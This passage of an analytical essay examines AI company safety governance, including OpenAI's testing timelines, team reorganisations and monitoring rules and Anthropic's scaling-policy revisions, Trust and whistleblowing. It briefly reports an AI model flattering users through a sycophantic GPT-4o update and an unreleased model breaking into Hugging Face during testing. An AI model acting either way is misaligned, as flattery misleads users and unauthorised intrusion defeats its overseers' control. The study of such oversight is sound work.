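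The Safety Advisory Group did gain one useful power, the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. In 2023 Murati had to ask a lawyer whether GPT-4 Turbo could skip the Deployment Safety Board. Under the 2025 rules, a similar question about the framework would go to the group. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

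OpenAI's written commitment to keep the board informed became weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised that directors would receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". The 2025 version gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports. But the SSC can require a report only on a matter it has heard of, and the directors in 2023 had trouble finding out about matters in the first place.

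Independent checks also became more conditional. Under the first version, qualified outsiders were to audit the test results, on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group or at the request of leadership or the board. Under the second, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and evaluators are available. OpenAI also gave less priority to its safety drills, which were meant partly to show how the rules would hold up under business pressure.

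Neither version sets a minimum number of days for testing.

### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

Since April 2025, OpenAI has also been able to adjust the safeguards it requires against a particular kind of danger if another company releases a model with high or critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

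A reasonable argument for this is that attackers will use a rival's model if it already helps anyone with a cyberattack. Strict limits on OpenAI's model would then prevent few attacks and would get in the way of honest users.

The least careful company could end up setting the standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 60, the duty to stay ahead of the rival would permit OpenAI to drop to 61. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

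An executive who wants to launch could always argue internally that a competitor had already released something worse, but since 2025 the clause has made this a recognised reason under the company's rules. The public admission is the most useful of the conditions, because staff and outsiders would then notice if the company used the clause.

### GPT-4o and the launch party

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it. According to the report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun, and the testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the newspaper's three sources, who all asked for anonymity because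 they feared retaliation.

A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously on its behalf, told the newspaper that he had realised time would be tight and had spoken to company leaders, including Murati, in April. He said they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team started rehearsing so that it could begin testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

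The team's representative said one week had been enough to complete the tests. He admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the company delayed the voice feature until the autumn because of safety tests. So it was willing to delay part of the product, but not the launch. This resembles the partial cooperation that Gibbons and Henderson describe.

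The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that testing took one week and that leadership had set the release date beforehand, but they disagree about whether the testing was good enough. The representative had helped plan the tests and would not have wanted to call them inadequate, but he was also in a good position to know whether the team had finished them. His admission that OpenAI should not repeat the process is more credible because it went against his own interest and his employer's.

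The critics were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety rules as an afterthought, though they did not think GPT-4o was dangerous and expected it to pass testing. Rosie Campbell later made a similar complaint about Microsoft's test in India.

Later evidence suggests that the staff were right to expect a pass. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that, in its evaluations so far, even its most advanced models without safeguards were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Those models were newer than GPT-4o and mostly more capable. The statement relies on OpenAI's own tests, but GPT-4o is unlikely to have posed a catastrophic risk that its successors did not.

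GPT-4o shows leadership's control over testing time, though it is a poor example of a dangerous release. Employees asked leadership to respect a new process, but leadership kept the release date, and nothing in the framework allowed the Preparedness team or the Safety Advisory Group to move it.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, also said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before GPT-4o came out, so he must have been describing earlier products.

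### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its recent models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

That detail is more informative than the comparison between months and days. If testers needed two months to find something in GPT-4, a team with a week would probably have missed it unless the team already knew what to look for. By 2025 OpenAI knew much better what to look for, partly because of what testers had learned from GPT-4.

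Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that automation had made testing faster and that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, as The Decoder also reported. The framework that OpenAI published a few days after the Financial Times article also relies on automated testing. OpenAI wrote in it that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts or laboratory studies.

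Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. Ten automated tests that each take a week would take ten weeks if run one after another, but only one week if run at the same time. But a laboratory study of whether a model helps beginners with biological work can't go faster than the laboratory work itself. People also need time to look at a strange result, think of an explanation and design another test. A tight schedule cuts into this kind of work first, even though it is the most likely to reveal a danger nobody predicted.

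GPT-4 is also an imperfect comparison for later models. It was a large advance over its predecessor, and it was released before the Preparedness Framework existed. Some later models were smaller advances, and a model that differs only slightly from one already tested needs less work. Six months of testing did not guarantee a good process, as Microsoft's test in India had shown.

### An update that felt wrong to expert testers

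A few weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI described a release it had gone ahead with even though testers had raised the right concern. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, even when this meant encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

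In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had said before the launch that the new GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off. Its standard test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable results over the testers' impression and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

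More time would not necessarily have helped. The experts had noticed a problem that the trial data did not capture, but they had no figure to set against the results. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI's decision-makers were a boss who already felt well informed, and the data made them confident enough to overrule the experts. People tend to like being flattered, which is why the update was bad and may also be why the trial was misleading.

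The Preparedness Framework probably would not have caught the update. It deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and covers a small update only if the model's capabilities have grown unexpectedly. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies.

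OpenAI said after the episode that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. This was a good response, and following it would have stopped the April update. But the people who want to launch a model still decide whether a tester's unease is serious enough to block it.

### How much a short test can miss

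A short test does not show that a release was unsafe, and its importance depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place.

Suppose a full round of testing detects a dangerous capability 90% of the time, a rushed round detects it 60% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous even though it has passed.

| Chance of danger before testing | After passing a full test | After passing a rushed test |
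|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Rushing the tests adds 0.6 percentage points of risk for a model that everyone expects to pass, and almost seven for a model with a one in five chance of being dangerous. GPT-4o was probably closer to the first case, so OpenAI's decision to test it in a week may have done little harm. Rushing would do much more harm with the models OpenAI was building two years later.

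The example also depends on the company's estimate of the danger before it tests, which can be badly wrong. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The staff who expected GPT-4o to pass were apparently right, but they relied on the same kind of judgement that failed in 2026.

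Short testing is therefore stronger evidence about the company than about any one model. A single rushed week of testing could be bad luck, but OpenAI's staff described one in 2024, and the Financial Times reported something similar a year later, after the company had promised more time. Either the promise did not last or OpenAI came to believe that automated tests had made it unnecessary. Heidecke's answer suggests the second. The answer may be sincere, but outsiders could judge it only if OpenAI published what its shorter tests had found and missed.

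### How a launch date turns a veto into advice

Refusing to release a model disrupts more of the company's plans as the launch date approaches. Early in a project, a delay loses the company some time. A week before the launch, the company may also have announced the product, reserved computing capacity and invited staff to a launch party. Each of these commitments raises G, the leader's gain from overruling a refusal. Testers who receive the finished model only in the last week have to object when G is highest.

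When the release date is fixed and there is no minimum testing period, the model is released even if testing is unfinished, unless someone finds a clear reason to stop it. Testers who have found nothing alarming but have not checked everything can only ask for more time, and leadership can refuse. Even an overseer with veto power would struggle to use it, because blocking a release is hard without evidence and the schedule limits how much evidence testers can gather.

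The fallback plan for GPT-4o sensibly addressed part of this problem. If OpenAI would have lost 120 by postponing the launch and 30 by launching the earlier version, the plan reduced the loss from a refusal by three quarters. The patient leader in the earlier example, who would lose 90 by breaking trust, would overrule a request to postpone but accept a switch to the earlier version. The plan gave the Preparedness team a way to refuse a launch that leadership had reason to accept, without changing the team's formal authority.

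OpenAI planned to fall back on an earlier version only if the tests turned up something alarming. It could instead have launched the earlier version in May unless the testers were satisfied with the newer one. The testers could then have taken three weeks or three months without delaying the launch, and the product team would have had a strong reason to help them finish. The plan already assumed that the earlier version was good enough to launch.

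OpenAI has since applied this principle to risk ratings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous without direct evidence that it had crossed a threshold, because the company could not rule it out. A missing result then leads to stronger safeguards. This takes little work if the safeguards already exist but a lot if OpenAI must first build them, so the principle will be hardest to follow when a model poses a new kind of danger.

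### Testing time and outside access in 2026

It is hard to say whether OpenAI's testers had more time in 2026 than in 2024. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company publishes the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but it does not have to publish how many days the testers had. Readers of these reports also may not learn whether anyone asked for more time.

OpenAI seems to have become more willing to delay releases. It held back models in 2026, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It has also started to ask for safety evidence much earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training a leading model with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards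 a model for successful behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in explains this change, because a check just before release is too late for a model that can do damage while its makers are still testing it.

Earlier checks should also help the testers in a dispute, because an objection raised during training comes before the company has announced a release date and is easier to accept. But OpenAI described these as initial guidelines and was still writing the framework that would make them a regular practice.

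Outside testers have gained better access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

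This should ease the problem the Financial Times described, in which outsiders had a few days with a model they had not seen before. Assessors who already know the company's systems can start sooner and ask better questions. They can also tell the public if they ran out of time, which an anonymous employee can do only at some risk. Their access still depends on OpenAI. The Frontier Governance Framework states only that the company "may" seek outside experts' views, and it refers readers to the voluntary Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

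Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has used automated monitors to watch its most capable models during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the company's safety, security and research teams. The clearest change is that these teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

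The monitoring rule makes stopping the default when work is unfinished, whereas the default with GPT-4o was to go ahead. The teams do not have to persuade the chief executive first. Leadership probably found the rule easier to accept because pausing one training run is a much smaller setback than missing a launch. The Preparedness Framework has no similar rule to postpone a release whenever testers have not finished.

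## Who can abolish the role or rewrite its rules

OpenAI introduced the rule about pausing within 30 minutes by its own decision and can withdraw it the same way. Any company can likewise abolish a team, committee or policy that it set up for itself.

A chief executive who is tired of a safety team's objections can therefore dissolve the team instead of overruling it, which prevents it from objecting again to the next model. Leadership may also lose less trust this way, because companies reorganise all the time and staff may not connect the change with any particular dispute. Often there will be no connection, which makes it hard to tell why a team was closed.

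### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, where Rosie Campbell worked, five months after dissolving the Superalignment team. According to The Mendocino Voice, the AGI Readiness team was particularly worried that a few companies would come to control most of the world's AI capability.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, announced the team's closure in October 2024 in the same message as his resignation. He did not explain why the team was closing. He said he was leaving because, after six years at the company, he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and because he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

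A company can lose a safety team's work even if it offers every member a new post. The economists in his group moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Campbell testified that she could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

Some of the projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, which OpenAI ended in February 2026, about 16 months later.

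In July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke was leaving, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke's responsibilities had included aligning current models and testing for dangerous capabilities. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

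Outsiders still can't be sure whether OpenAI also disbanded the Preparedness team that month. A company that can close a team without anyone's permission also doesn't have to make the closure public.

### Separate or merged safety teams

The people who train a model make hundreds of small decisions about data, rewards and tests. Safety researchers who work beside them hear about these decisions early, when changing one may take an afternoon, while a separate team may not hear about them until the model is finished. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that having a separate team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

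Merging research and safety could also help safety teams get resources. Jan Leike had to ask research executives for computing power and often did not get it. A vice president who runs both research and safety can choose to move chips from one to the other without asking anyone.

The case against merging is that one manager must then weigh research deadlines against safety concerns. If a separate head of safety loses an argument with the head of research, the two can take it to the chief executive, who hears both sides. A single vice president can settle the matter alone, and the chief executive may never learn that anyone disagreed. Even a conscientious manager can talk herself out of a concern when she is also responsible for the deadline, so the objection does not depend on Glaese's character.

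Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a further drawback. If safety staff understand a risk nine times in ten, and their manager independently understands it five times in ten, the staff have real authority in the 45% of cases where they understand the risk and she does not. If she also runs research and understands the risk eight times in ten, that share falls to 18%. She may make better decisions because she knows more, but those decisions depend more on her own priorities.

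In 2024 critics also worried about Altman's power. OpenAI's reorganisation that year appeared to put more power directly under him, and its new Safety and Security Committee consisted of Altman and three other directors. The committee has since gained an independent chair, Zico Kolter.

The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. A merger probably gives safety researchers more influence over daily work that nobody feels strongly about, and less over a contested launch. OpenAI's merger may well have been an improvement if serious harm is likely to start with many small choices in training, but the loss of a separate reporting line to top leadership matters more if harm is likely to start with a few releases that leadership badly wants.

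OpenAI could produce evidence on this by comparing the year before the merger with the year after, using figures such as the share of safety recommendations that researchers adopted, how early in training safety staff made them, and how many disagreements reached the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee. If researchers adopted more recommendations and disagreements still reached the top, that would favour the merger. A drop in disagreements alone would be ambiguous, because staff might agree more often or might have given up raising objections. The outside organisations that now examine OpenAI from within could ask employees in confidence whether they had dropped an objection and why.

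A company could also put safety researchers in the model teams and let the most senior of them raise an objection with the board's committee without the vice president's permission. This would keep most of the benefits of both arrangements, but leadership could end it as easily as they set it up.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Companies can change their safety rules as well as their teams. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

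Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding. For example, a developer whose models could automate top-level research should make a strong argument that not even users backed by a powerful state could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

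Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until it matches them.

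Neither duty applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most expensive. Anthropic clarified in an April update that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but a safety officer who wants a pause can no longer point to a rule that requires one.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise of more disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades in public but does not treat as binding. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

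### Anthropic's reasons

In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said its tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

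Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. In 2023 it expected that some later safeguards would be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. A RAND report described the strictest level of model security, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

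The third consideration was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, though it said this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was entitled to change it. But people had valued the promise to pause because it was supposed to hold even when pausing hurt the company.

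The timing fits the model of a leader who defers as long as deferring is easy. In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect, as the old policy required, and found the burden reasonable. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have been ruinous or impossible. Rewriting the policy is better than breaking it in secret, and the argument about careless competitors may be correct. But the rewrite also means that the commitment to pause was never tested by a serious temptation to break it.

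Semafor reported that one board member favored more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has himself tied to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. The ropes held because his crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied. Anthropic had nobody with similar orders to hold it to its own rules.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can object but cannot block a change. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can lawfully give no advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

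Besides approving models jointly with the chief executive, the officer interprets the policy and oversees whether it gets enough resources. The policy relies on phrases such as "strong argument" and "strong evidence", so a strict officer and a lenient one could reach opposite decisions about the same model without any change to the policy's text.

Anthropic has put some checks on the officer. Staff can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must also go to a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports.

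The post has little protection. It exists because Anthropic wrote in the policy that it would maintain the post, and the board can delete that sentence. Read literally, the rules require the officer to join in proposing the deletion, but the policy has no rule against first replacing the officer with someone more agreeable, who could then sign the proposal.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has a stronger legal basis because its main power comes from shares. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. At first they could choose one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*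 (2023). They now choose four of seven.

Before the stock market listing, abolishing this power through the company's charter would have been difficult. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But loops presumed that the agreement governing the Trust, which was not public in October 2026, gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust.

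Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, with a new division of votes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. They use it to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

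The new structure also limits the Trust. One of the four directors it chooses is "designated". When the Trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. The founders elect three directors and the Trust chooses its other three freely, so the designated director can decide which side has a majority.

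OpenAI's staff decided the outcome of the November 2023 dispute by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal, more orderly way to decide a similar dispute, but the Trust would still need their support. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left.

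The trustees also have to use their power. Jay Kreps, one of their directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, even though the Trust had the right to a majority. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie.

Even a full set of directors might not help in an urgent dispute. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If management released such a model, the Trust could replace directors, who could then replace management, but the model would already be in use. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October the four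 trustees were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. They may be good at judging whether a company is well run, but they would need advice on whether a model is safe.

Anthropic eased that problem in April 2026. According to the company, version 3.2 of its scaling policy entitles the trustees to regular briefings and lets them request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve who conducts it. But these powers come from the policy, as does the trustees' right to refuse a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The board could remove any of them after merely consulting the trustees.

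| What could change | Who can change it | Independent consent |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI safety team | Company leadership | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and officer propose; board approves | None; the Trust is consulted |
| Responsible Scaling Officer's post | Same as the policy | None; the Trust is consulted |
| Trust's powers under the policy | Same as the policy | None; the Trust is consulted |
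| Trust's right to choose directors | Several parties, including shareholders | The Trust's, under the charter before the listing |

The trustees can replace most of the board's members if it strips their powers. But that would be a drastic response to one amendment, and the fight over the designated director might come first. Stokel-Walker reported that changing the governance structure has required substantial agreement among several parties since the listing, while the policy remains much easier to change.

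### Telling a lesson from a concession

A safety policy that nobody could change would soon be a bad one, because tests go out of date and some rules prove pointless. But a company that changes its policy under commercial pressure will also say it has learned something, and may believe it.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision seems to reflect lessons from experience. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, which on its face weakens the rule. But Anthropic also published a list of its failures under the old rule. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for bringing out everything a model can do. Anthropic argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed testing. Staff could check this explanation against their own experience, and it did not depend on what any competitor was doing.

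A smaller change in May 2025 is more suspicious. In the same month that it put its third-level safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The original wording may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in loosening it just as it began to apply.

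Three signs can help outsiders distinguish the two kinds of revision.

- **Notice.** A company that has learned something from two years of testing can usually wait another 60 days to change its rules. A company that wants to release a model next week can't. Notice is therefore cheap for the first company and expensive for the second, and it gives staff time to object.
- **Published reasons.** These are most useful when they are specific enough to turn out wrong. "Our tests were inconclusive" can be checked against the test results, and "the environment has changed" can hardly be checked at all.
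- **Consent of an independent body.** The body must be able to refuse and keep its position afterwards. Consulting it is much weaker, because the company can listen politely and go ahead.

Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision well, but the process was poor because the public got no notice and the Trust had no veto. The company published a detailed argument and admitted where its earlier plan had failed. It also kept a duty to delay that depends on competitors' behaviour, as one would expect if it meant what it said about competitors. Part of the revision reflects what Anthropic learned about how little the tests could prove, but the end of the unilateral pause looks more like a concession to pressure, made in advance.

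These signs matter less when a company tightens its rules. The change that gave the trustees briefings, for example, didn't need 60 days' notice. A sensible amendment procedure could let a company strengthen its policy at once but require notice and the Trust's consent to weaken it. Some revisions do both, as version 3.0 did by adding Risk Reports and removing the pause. The trustees would be the natural choice to decide whether such a revision should be treated as strengthening or weakening the policy. Anthropic's board could adopt this procedure quickly, but it could repeal it just as quickly unless the requirement were written into the company's charter.

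## Resigning, warning the public and being dismissed

Safety staff cannot stop a company from rewriting a rule they relied on, but they can object or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee quits, and *voice* means trying to change the organisation by complaining to a manager or the public.

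The threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they could lose. But someone who has resigned can no longer threaten to leave, and no longer attends the meetings where the company makes its decisions. Hirschman also pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to try voice first.

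A threat to resign works only if the leader wants the person to stay. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together, and the directors gave way within days. A single safety researcher has much less leverage, and a chief executive who is tired of their objections may be glad to see them go.

Quitting an AI company because its models might harm everyone also does not protect the researcher from that harm, whereas a customer who stops buying an unreliable car no longer has to drive it. Hirschman expected people in the researcher's position to keep objecting from outside. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts made objecting very expensive.

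### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise had no end date, and employees could not reveal that they had made it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on May 17, 2024, the day Jan Leike publicly explained his resignation.

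Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. On May 22 Piper published a second article, based on leaked documents. The documents showed that Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those passages, but his company had been using the threat.

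OpenAI's power to block share sales mattered because employees could usually sell only when the company arranged it. A former employee could have kept shares worth millions on paper but been unable to sell them. In some of the cases Piper examined, people had seven days to decide whether to sign.

OpenAI told former employees on May 23 that it would not cancel their vested shares. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Those released could then criticise OpenAI but still could not reveal its confidential information.

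This is the clearest case of a company changing its policy after a safety employee left and spoke out. OpenAI dropped the clause in less than a week, probably because no launch depended on it and few people would want to join a company that threatened to take back their pay.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the right-to-warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. According to The New York Times, his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and he expected to lose them. OpenAI's change of policy let him keep them.

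Because he refused to sign, he was free to describe the terms, which people who had signed could not do without breaking their promise. Such an agreement is hard to keep secret when many people leave. If each departing employee has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 18% among ten employees and 87% among 100.

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to tell anyone, so the public depends on employees to speak out.

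They asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics through their shares;
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation;
- let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

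The last request is much harder to accept than the others, because a company cannot take back a technical secret once it is public, and an employee may wrongly conclude that the other channels have failed. The signers partly met these objections by agreeing that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. But a warning without confidential details may be useless, since an employee who says only that testing was rushed gives outsiders no way to judge whether it mattered.

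OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said people who had signed them could still raise safety concerns. It added a similar assurance to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. Neither company gave staff the right to publish confidential information, and that right became the subject of OpenAI's dispute with three researchers two years later.

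### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on February 9, 2026. He wrote that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. He also wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a decision he had opposed, so his letter is poor evidence about any particular dispute.

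Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, wrote in a New York Times essay on February 11 that she had resigned that week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising built on this information would let companies manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles, but thought the income would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules later.

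Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described him as a pretraining researcher, meaning he worked on the first and largest stage of building a model, not on a safety team. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop this technology.

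Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His resignation was therefore a warning about what he expected, and he was less able than a longer-serving employee to say how Anthropic settled internal arguments.

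Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He knew the work far better than Coxon did. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger can keep arguing inside the company, but people who stay risk having their objections discounted. Hirschman discussed US officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could therefore ignore them, while the presence of a dissenter reassured everyone that the government had considered both sides.

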